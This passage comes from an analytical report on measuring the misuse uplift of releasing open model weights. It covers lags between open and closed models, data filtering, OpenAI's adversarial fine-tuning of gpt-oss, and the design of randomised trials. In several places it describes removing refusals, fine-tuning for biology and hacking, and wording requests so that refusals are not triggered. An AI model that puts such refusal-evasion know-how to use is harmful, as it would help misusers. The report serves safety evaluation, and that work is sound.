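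Gains can be negative when people switch to a tool that works less well for them. Suppose the developer publishes only the base version, and users succeed with it 8% of the time because they struggle to get usable answers. Those who gave up an older open model lose a percentage point, and the average effect in the second example falls to 0.4 points. If they notice and go back to the older model, the release still helps the other half of users, and the average over all 1,000 rises to 0.9 points. A base model that does worse than existing tools on average can therefore still add to misuse if the people it works badly for stop using it.

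### People who would not have tried

The calculation so far assumes that everyone would have attempted the fraud with or without the new model. A release may also draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. They would have had no successes without the model, so all of their successes count as extra. Ten entrants with a 10% success rate add one extra success to the 24 from existing users. On average, each entrant adds over four times as many extra successes as an existing user, and 240 entrants would double the effect of the release.

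Some people might attempt misuse because it looks easier once the weights are released. Others might already have had the skill but feared that a hosted provider would report them. Open weights could matter more to this second group than any improvement in the model's answers, because these people can run the model at home, where no provider can see what they do.

Trials miss these entrants because researchers recruit participants, usually pay them, and give both groups the same task, so everyone makes an attempt whether or not they have the model. Such a trial can measure the model's effect on success per attempt but not on the number of attempts. With 240 entrants, the release in the example leads to 1,240 attempts and 124 successes, compared with 1,000 attempts and 76 successes without it. A perfect trial of existing users would find the gain of 2.4 points and imply 24 extra successes,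 when the true number is 48.

Analysts cannot simply scale up a trial's results by the number of entrants, because entrants may differ from the trial's participants. Kline and Walters studied a similar problem when they simulated making Head Start more attractive, for example with better transport. They predicted that the programme would draw in less enthusiastic families, whose children would gain more than existing participants if the alternative was home care. But they also predicted that more of the newcomers would come from other preschools and gain little from switching. These effects partly cancelled out, and the average gain rose modestly as the programme grew.

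For misuse, it is unclear whether a 10% success rate is too high or too low. It is too high if a release mainly attracts beginners, but may be too low if it mainly attracts skilled people whom monitoring had deterred. Researchers could offer volunteers a model and count how many take up a harmless task unprompted, but that count would be a poor guide to how many people would start committing crimes.

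### How long the advantage lasts

Alternatives improve with time, as they did during the Head Start experiment. Among children who entered the lottery at age three and attended Head Start because of the offer, 28% would otherwise have been in another preschool in the first year, and 72% in the second. Many state programmes accept only four-year-olds, so the children had more options a year later. Families without an offer also reapplied to Head Start, and the share of their children in the programme rose from 15% to 49%. In Kline and Walters's 2016 figures, the effect of an offer on test scores fell from 0.194 standard deviations to 0.087. The estimated effect of attending fell much less, from 0.278 to 0.245, although the second figure is imprecise. On these estimates, the offer lost much of its effect because more children without one attended Head Start anyway.

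The number of successes a release adds also depends on how soon another developer would have published a comparable open model. Suppose 1,000 people use the new model over a year, spread evenly, and it raises their chance of success by 2.4 percentage points on average. If nobody else would have published a comparable model that year, the release adds 24 successes. If another developer would have published one after four months, people could have used that instead for the rest of the year, so the release adds only 24 × 4/12 = 8 successes.

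In this example, each month of waiting adds two successes to the estimate. The estimate also depends on how fast people change tools. If everyone took two months to adopt the second model, the total would be 12 instead of 8.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has measured a related quantity, the lag between closed and open models. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, it estimated that the lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model scored higher in at least 5% of the simulations it ran to represent uncertainty in the scores.

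That rule is lenient. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag was six months. In the example, changing only the rule raises the release's effect from 8 successes to 12. Epoch AI's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

The lag tends to be longer in tests closer to misuse. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, six to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had found a lag of four to seven months in the same field, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). FutureSearch reports that a US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. An analyst worried about hacking should therefore be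 wary of the four-month average.

All these figures describe the past, but a developer needs a forecast. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1, the open model that matched it 4.3 months later. Nobody could have measured that lag in September. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, and we can't tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model would reach that score.

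Benchmarks can also distort the measured lag in either direction. The LessWrong post points out that the first model to pass a threshold often does so partly by luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to be lucky, and the lag looks too long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores, which would make the measured lag too short. It also expected Chinese open-weight developers to face funding difficulties that would affect their models three to nine months later, so the lag could grow.

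Even if estimated perfectly, this lag would equal the wait in the example only when a developer at the closed frontier publishes the weights of its newest model, because other open developers would then need roughly the full lag to match it. If the new model is only slightly better than existing open ones, a comparable model may be weeks away. A developer that publishes such a model and assumes a six-month head start will overstate the effect of its release.

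#### When a release shortens the lag

The four-month wait assumes no release, but a release can change how soon other models appear. Other developers can train the published weights further, copy design choices, or use the model's answers as training data. Base weights are particularly useful because developers can apply their own post-training without first undoing someone else's.

A developer's forecast of when a rival will publish a comparable model can look right when it was wrong, because the rival may have used the released weights. Suppose the rival publishes four months after the release, as predicted, but built its model from those weights and would otherwise have needed nine months. The correct figure is then 18 extra successes, not the 8 implied by the four-month forecast.

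A release can also make better models arrive sooner. Say someone would have published a model with a 12% success rate after twelve months, but building on the released weights lets them publish it after nine. For three months, 250 people have a model that is two percentage points better than they would have had otherwise, which adds five successes. The developer of the first model would miss these successes if it stopped counting once comparable models became available.

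A release could also have the opposite effect, since a rival may abandon its own open model when a good one is already free. Epoch AI's averages record when models of a given quality appeared but cannot show which of them depended on earlier releases. Until someone measures that dependence, analysts should report results for several possible waits rather than assume the observed lag would have been the same without the release.

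### Switching to another kind of attack

People can change their method as well as their tool. Suppose 100 people commit telephone fraud with a success rate of 8%, then switch to online fraud because a new model raises their rate to 10%. In statistics on online fraud, they look like new entrants who add ten successes. But they would have had eight successes by telephone, so the total number of successful frauds rises by only two.

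Criminologists call switching from one method to another displacement, and they usually study it when a method becomes harder. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations of officials outside them rose. Terrorists had apparently kept the same goals and switched to methods that were still easier.

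Ordinary criminals seem to switch less. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26% of their 574 observations, while in 27% crime also fell beyond what the measure targeted. Where the studies let them compare the amounts, less crime was usually displaced than prevented. The evaluators could have missed some switching because they had to guess where to look for it, but the review gives little support to the idea that criminals who lose one method always find another.

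This evidence applies only indirectly, because a model release makes a method easier rather than harder. It suggests that an analyst should subtract much of the harm that a determined terrorist organisation would have done by other means, but should not assume that all the new online fraud by opportunistic fraudsters replaces some other crime.

The analyst should subtract harm as well as numbers of crimes, though, because the new method may do more harm per crime than the old one. If each telephone fraud takes $1,000 and each online fraud takes $5,000, the 100 people who switched would have stolen $8,000 in 8 telephone frauds and now steal $50,000 in 10 online frauds. The number of frauds rises by a quarter, while the losses are more than six times as large.

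## Comparing models without human participants

The cheapest way to estimate uplift is to compare models without human participants. Testers give the new model and its alternatives the same tasks, and treat the difference in scores as an upper limit on how much more the new model could help people. They can repeat the comparison whenever a rival publishes a model, and include tasks that no researcher would give volunteers.

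Testers need a set of tasks related to the misuse, a way to mark the answers, and the models, each equipped with the tools and further training that a serious misuser would give it. Each model gets one score. If the new model solves 45% of the tasks and the best alternative solves 42%, the testers conclude that people would gain at most about 3 percentage points by switching.

Four assumptions connect the scores to that conclusion:

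- The tasks cover the steps at which people get stuck.
- The testers get as much out of the new model as any misuser would. If they don't, the gap comes out too small.
- They try equally hard with the alternatives. If they don't, the gap comes out too large.
- People's success rises by no more than one point for each extra point on the test.

The last assumption can easily be false. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. Someone who gets each step right 80% of the time with the older model completes the project 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. If a new model raises the rate to 90% per step, they complete it 35% of the time, so a 10-point gap on single steps becomes a 24-point gap on the project. Between two weak models that manage 20% and 30% of steps, the same 10-point gap makes almost no difference, because the project succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts with either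 model.

A score gap therefore sets an upper limit on uplift only if the test resembles the whole task. It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that there is little reason to expect the new model's answers to help people more if it doesn't beat the alternatives on any relevant test.

### Base weights against tuned weights

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is harder because the two respond differently to the same request. The base model has no trained refusals, which raises its score on harmful requests, but it also lacks trained helpfulness and may follow a question with more questions, which lowers its score. Users can add the helpfulness later, and the raw score doesn't account for the work this takes.

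In an invented example, both versions contain the knowledge to answer 60% of a set of harmful questions, but one gives usable replies more often than the other.

| Version | Usable replies | Correct and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, as published | 10% | 6% |
| Base, as published | 50% | 30% |
| Base, after training to follow instructions | 90% | 54% |
| Tuned, with refusals removed | 95% | 57% |

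The base version looks 24 points more dangerous than the tuned version if testers compare the files as published, but it is 3 points less dangerous if they compare the best that a user could make of each file. People can remove an open tuned model's refusals cheaply, so the comparison of adapted versions is more relevant for most misusers. Those without the skill can download a copy that somebody else has altered. The 24-point gap would matter only until such a copy appeared, or if the developer published the base weights but kept the tuned version on its own servers.

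The last column follows a measure from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), which multiplies a model's accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The "safety gap" is the difference in this product before and after safeguards are removed. The gap grew with model size in two families of open models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual weights). Larger models contain more hazardous knowledge, so removing their refusals exposes more of it. A published model's refusal rate is therefore a particularly poor guide to the risk of releasing it when the model is large.

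The measure can overrate base models because it counts correct guesses as knowledge. The knowledge test offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing and complies with every request scores 25%. A tuned model that answers 80% of questions correctly and complies with a fifth of requests scores 16%. Testers can avoid this by subtracting the 25% expected from guessing before they multiply accuracy by the compliance rate.

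One advantage of multiple-choice tests is that testers can measure a base model's knowledge directly, by checking which option it assigns the highest probability, even if it would refuse to answer or would ramble. For written plans or computer tasks, they first have to train the base model to follow instructions, or they will mistake its trouble following them for a lack of knowledge.

Further training of a base model costs little if light tuning is enough, as it was for GPT-3. But recent reasoning models were trained at length on problems with checkable answers, which costs far more. A misuser who starts from the published tuned version doesn't have to pay for that training, which is a reason to expect that also releasing the base version would add little misuse.

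Releasing the base weights could add more misuse if the developer had suppressed dangerous knowledge only after pretraining, because the base model would still have that knowledge. Even this may matter less than it seems. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites many studies in which a few steps of further training undid such suppression.

### Filtering the pretraining data

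Unlike refusal training, data filtering changes the base model. The developer removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so both the base model and any version tuned from it contain less information about that subject. Filtering is one of the few protections for published base weights that users cannot simply switch off.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several base models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, and no better than chance on one version of the test, with no visible loss in other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training, on about 300 million tokens, meant to teach the subject back. That was over ten times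 as much training as models whose safeguards were added after pretraining could withstand.

But the filtered models did well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and someone planning misuse could find such passages with a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can usually read it too, so the model would add little. So a filtered model with web access can get a high score and still give little uplift over web search. Testers will miss this if they don't compare the model with web search alone.

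Rathi and Radford removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about a 30th. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

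A model pretrained without data on a subject may still learn it quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and then measured how much medical text a model needed to match one trained on unfiltered data at predicting medical articles. A model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, roughly 0.0005% of its pretraining tokens. When they added steps at regular intervals during pretraining that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents, the requirement rose to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much but still only 0.01% of pretraining.

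These numbers seem hard to reconcile with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference is probably partly because models relearn the vocabulary and style of medical articles faster than the facts they need to answer questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a model that had caught up on the articles still did worse on medical questions than one that had only been through filtering. Testers who want to know how long a filter will stay effective should therefore measure the ability that a misuser needs.

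Filtering made little visible difference in a large commercial model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) studied gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. This comparison mainly tests the effect of halving data, not removing it. A model may learn a fact just as well from reading it 50 times as 100, but it would have to work the fact out if it never read it.

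Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering can work for whole fields of science or engineering, but seems to fail for narrower scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxic language. They also complain that developers often don't publish how much data they removed. Without that figure, or a test of the base model, a developer's statement that it filtered the data is weak evidence about the risk of releasing the weights.

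Even a good filter prevents little misuse if people can turn to an equally capable open model without one.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, developers of open models usually reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a figure that would still be valid after users altered the model. They reasoned that if a very capable adversary could not make the model dangerous enough, weaker ones could not either.

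OpenAI imagined an adversary with technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, since training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. OpenAI then acted as the adversary by training one version of gpt-oss-120b further for biology and another for hacking. It kept both versions private.

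Wallace and colleagues made two comparisons. One was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below "High", the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The other was with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

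| Biology test | Further-trained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
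| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1; others not tested |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capability already available from open models, without substantially advancing it.

The comparison with the open models was uneven, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a web browser but did not train the other models further. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst-case capabilities. It therefore overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which is the cautious direction for an upper limit. Too little effort on gpt-oss would understate that risk, and their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the documents that had been filtered out.

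In hacking, the extra training barely helped. The model practised on 264 security puzzles, but its gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model broke into any of the testers' five simulated computer networks without hints. By extrapolation, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live system.

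The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. These weaknesses have little to do with hacking, and developers work on them for ordinary commercial reasons. A later open model could therefore be much better at hacking even if nobody trained it for that purpose.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the further-trained model did not reach "High" in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision to release, along with threat models and available safeguards.

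The study started from a nearly finished tuned model, so it does not measure what publishing a base version would have added. It does provide some indirect evidence, because most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, and neither requires the base weights.

### The dispute over the gpt-oss comparison

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI's approach was "based on a moving target", relied on internal frameworks and lacked external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

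OpenAI reports that it first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and that SecureBio found the further-trained gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the process, so OpenAI added them and found that they were competitive with its further-trained model. Had OpenAI finished a little earlier, the same weights would have looked like a larger advance over existing models.

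An estimate of marginal risk should fall when rival models are released, and the new rivals did reduce what gpt-oss could add. This is a weakness only if nothing else limits the total risk. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of small increases in risk could add up to a dangerous one. OpenAI did have a fixed limit, its "High" level, but outsiders could not check it.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of three outside reviewers of the method. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11. METR made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth asked for clear criteria for calling a model "High". OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally, but it did not share them.

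METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether the release was a good idea. Because METR did review the work, the charge of no oversight is fair only if it means that nobody outside OpenAI could see the pass mark or stop the release.

The review also identified a case that the worst-case reasoning left out. A biology start-up with more resources than OpenAI's imagined adversary might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the resulting model. Misusers could then start from that model without paying for the retraining.

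### Open models in 2026

The open models that followed were much stronger. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released in June 2026. Overall, it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking it performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, The Decoder reported.

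In July 2026, Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model and planned to publish its weights 11 days later. Between those dates, UK AISI and the US agency CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11 on average, and the best US hosted models had averaged 28.5. On a separate test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

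If misusers would otherwise have used an open model, the comparison with GLM-5.2 is the relevant one for a decision about the weights. It shows a clear advance, unlike most of the gpt-oss results. The comparison with the best hosted models, where Kimi K3 seems to add nothing, is misleading because the testers switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so someone who needs help with an attack might get less from a stronger hosted model that blocks the request than from a weaker open one.

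Tests of refusals give less stable results. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack without stating one, so its refusals depended heavily on the wording. CAISI did not test copies with the refusals removed, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

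Testers can separate a model's refusals from its ability by running it with different safeguards. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio tested a hosted OpenAI model with all safeguards, without the outer filters, and with no biological safeguards. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused the requests in one biology test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A developer planning an open release could use the same design to compare the base model, the tuned model, and a tuned model without refusals.

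Thinking Machines, the US company behind the open model Inkling, describes its approach to release decisions in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready. It favours releasing in stages and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. It is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence, which would mean that a strong base model need not be dangerous.

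### When test scores predict what people can do

Low scores are usually more informative than high ones. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly in simulated networks probably lacks skills it would need to carry out an attack by itself, while a model that does well may still fail against a real company. The network that Kimi K3 attacked, for example, had no active defenders, no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, and a way in that its builders had deliberately included.

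If a person can supply the step that the model gets wrong, a low score is weak evidence that releasing the weights would add little misuse. The evidence is strongest when the testers have tried hard to raise the score and the likely misusers are beginners.

The form of the questions also affects the results. On a widely used multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made a stricter version by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and its rivals, all the models beat a strong expert's 63% on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, but none reached the expert level on the two tests that required them to find and fix errors in laboratory protocols and answer in their own words.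 The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the models were better advisers than experts.

Models may also have seen public tests during training. On a public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 42% and 61%. GLM-5.2's score was 86% of Opus 4.8's on the public test and 69% on the private one. The gap may have widened only because the private test was harder in ways that suited Opus 4.8, but a developer who relied on the public test could have overestimated how much its model added.

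A model's scores should predict real outcomes best when the model performs most of the task itself. In an automated attack on a computer network, a person chooses the target and the model carries out the steps, so a realistic simulation comes close to the real task. Laboratory work depends far more on a person's manual skill and judgement, and in one trial, novices showed no clear gain from using models with high biology scores.

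Comparing two similar models is also more reliable than predicting how many people will succeed. If the same people would use both models in the same way, their inexperience would hold them back about equally with either one, so the model with the higher score would probably help them more.

That reasoning doesn't hold for base and tuned versions, because people use them differently. Suppose professional testers get 54% from an adapted base model and 57% from a tuned model without refusals, as in the earlier example. Beginners might get 10% from the base model because they cannot adapt it properly, and 40% from the tuned one because they only have to ask. The testers' 3-point gap would then hide a 30-point gap among beginners, which only a study with real users could reveal.

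## Designing a randomised trial of open weights

To measure how much a new set of weights helps real users, researchers can assign people at random to different tools, set them all the same task and count how many succeed. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of a study based on interviews with 16 practitioners, discusses 16 studies of how much AI helps users, all from mid-2025 or earlier. Fifteen assigned people at random, and seven looked at worst-case misuse. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The practitioners did not expect to publish three of the studies, because of commercial or security concerns.

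### Four arms and what each pair measures

A trial meant to inform a decision about open weights needs at least four groups of participants, known as arms:

1. web search, with AI tools blocked
2. web search and a hosted safety-tuned model, with the safeguards that ordinary customers meet
3. web search and the best open model already available
4. web search and the new base model, with realistic technical support

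Every arm keeps web search because people who have a model still search the web. In an eight-week laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), even the participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The safeguards in the hosted arm also affect the result. Hong and colleagues gave participants hosted models without the usual safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests. That suits a study of how much the models can help, but in a four-arm trial it would overstate the help misusers get from hosted models and so understate what open weights add.

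Technical support is the hardest part of the base arm to define. Soon after a real release, somebody would probably share a version that follows instructions and has a chat window. Researchers can give participants such a version on a working machine, with a technician who fixes software problems but gives no advice on the task. Participants with the existing open model should get the same chat window and technician, or researchers will mistake the benefits of better support for an effect of the new model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends identical interfaces across arms for this reason.

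Four arms give six comparisons, each with its own estimand:

| Comparison | What the difference in success measures |
|---|---|
| Hosted model minus web search | What hosted models already add |
| Existing open model minus web search | What earlier open releases already add |
| Existing open model minus hosted model | Whether open models already help misusers more than hosted ones do |
| New base model minus web search | The gain for people who would otherwise have no AI |
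| New base model minus hosted model | The gain for people who would otherwise use a hosted model |
| New base model minus existing open model | The gain for people who would otherwise run an older open model |

An analyst can weight the new base model's gain over each of the three alternatives by the share of misusers who would otherwise have chosen that alternative. The comparison with the existing open model usually matters most, because that model's weights are already public and offer the same privacy.

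A complete estimand also specifies the people, the outcome and the period. For example, among adults who have taken a single university biology course, it could be the difference in the share who finish a set task within eight weeks when offered the new base model rather than the existing open one.

If the developer also plans to publish a tuned version, the trial needs a fifth arm with that version, adapted as a misuser would adapt it. The difference between the base and tuned arms shows what the base weights add to the release.

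### Recruiting stand-ins for misusers

Researchers can't recruit criminals, so they recruit people with similar knowledge. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) set a minimum and a maximum level of expertise for a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and the study ended with 527 usable participants.

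Volunteers also differ from misusers in motivation. A bonus for success makes them try harder, but Paskov and colleagues point out that it also gives people in the control group a reason to cheat. People who rely on AI every day may decline to join a trial that could limit them to web search, and the trial would then miss the people best able to use the new model.

Skill with AI matters especially for a base model, since a user who knows how to adapt it may gain much more than a beginner. The guidelines recommend measuring AI skill and subject knowledge before assigning people to arms. In a trial with fewer than 500 people, researchers should then randomise in small blocks within each skill level. For example, they could randomly assign two of every eight skilled users to each of the four arms. This keeps the arms balanced but does not provide enough people to compare the effects on beginners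 and experts. The guidelines estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself.

### Safe proxy tasks and blind scoring

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so researchers use a harmless proxy task that calls for similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a common but complex procedure. Hong and colleagues used five ordinary laboratory tasks that together resemble a more worrying workflow. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another warned that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on untested routes.

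Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether proxy tasks are valid. Experts would score tasks on features such as complexity, required knowledge and time, and combine the scores into an index of similarity. Researchers would then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In a worked example with assumed parameters, a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being valid, but even a proxy with a similarity of zero has a 68% chance. The suggested standard for validity is also low. It requires a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the real task, so the proxy would account for only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

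Using harmless proxy tasks can also hide the effect of releasing base weights, because a safety-tuned model will help with them. If the hosted model refuses 80% of requests about the real task and none about the proxy, the trial removes a difference between hosted and base models that it was meant to measure. Researchers could ask the provider to treat the proxy topic as forbidden and apply its normal filters to it. Or they could measure refusals separately on real requests, but they would then have to guess how often a determined user would get round them.

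Graders should not know which tool each participant used. Gupta and colleagues had at least two technical and two operational experts rate every plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and called in another expert when two ratings were far apart. Hong and colleagues gave participants pseudonyms, had two couriers collect the samples, and mixed samples from both arms before testing them. They also wrote the analysis code before learning who was in which arm.

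Participants always know whether they have AI, and those who expect it to help may work harder. Researchers can still hide which model each participant has. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new open model with an existing one, Kimi K3, using aliases for both. A hosted model is harder to disguise because participants may recognise its refusals.

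### Training, fixed versions and contamination

Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in AI use before assigning them to arms. Training only the people who receive a model would mix the effect of the training with that of the model. Four hours may be too little. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might show little uplift now but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Some participants in a trial of open weights should get weeks of practice first, because the weights will stay public for years.

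The tools should stay the same throughout the trial. Paskov and colleagues identified nine problems and judged only one to be specific to language models, which is that the model can change during the study without the researchers noticing. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity trial found that a hosted model had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants received GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result applies to a changing set of models. Open weights are easier to study because researchers can keep the same files and settings. For the hosted arm, they need the provider to guarantee a fixed version. If the provider can't, running all the arms at the same time at least prevents an update from affecting one arm's early participants and another's late ones.

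Contamination occurs when people use a tool meant for another arm. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the study's laptops and network, including the AI summaries in search engines, and put the two arms in separate rooms. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the web-only arm admitted to occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change any conclusion. Practitioners suggested an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. In a four-arm trial, the researchers would also have to stop participants from sharing open model files or using a hosted chatbot at home.

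### Being offered a model and using it

Some people barely use the tool they receive. In Hong and colleagues' AI arm, use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Comparing everyone in one arm with everyone in another therefore measures the effect of being offered a tool, called the intention-to-treat effect. Dropping the non-users would undo the randomisation.

They can instead estimate the effect of use from the offer:

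Effect of use = effect of offer ÷ (share using the tool when offered it − share using it when not).

Using the random offer as an instrumental variable gives the average effect for people who use the tool because of the offer, if the offer changes results only through use and never puts anyone off using the tool. In the following invented example, nobody uses a model from another arm.

| Arm | Success rate | Effect of offer, against web search | Share who use the model | Effect of use |
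|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 8% | | | |
| Existing open model | 12% | 4 points | 80% | 5 points |
| New base model | 11% | 3 points | 50% | 6 points |

Offering the existing model helps more because more people use it, but the new model helps its users more. This does not prove that the new model is better, since the half who kept using it might have gained 6 points from the existing one too. But a small offer effect can come from a tool being hard to use rather than weak. That difficulty may disappear within months of a release as other people build better software around the weights.

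*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating the offer effect as the main result and the effect of use as a check. Researchers must decide in advance what counts as use. The guidelines' example is using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. With that threshold, the formula would overstate the effect of use if people who used the tool for half their tasks also benefited, because it would credit their gains to the heavier users.

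### How many people the trial needs

The required number depends on the two success rates and on how often the researchers accept being wrong. The usual standards are a two-sided 5% test and 80% statistical power. If there is no difference between two arms, the test will wrongly report one, in either direction, 5% of the time. If there is a difference of the expected size, the trial will detect it 80% of the time. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

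n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

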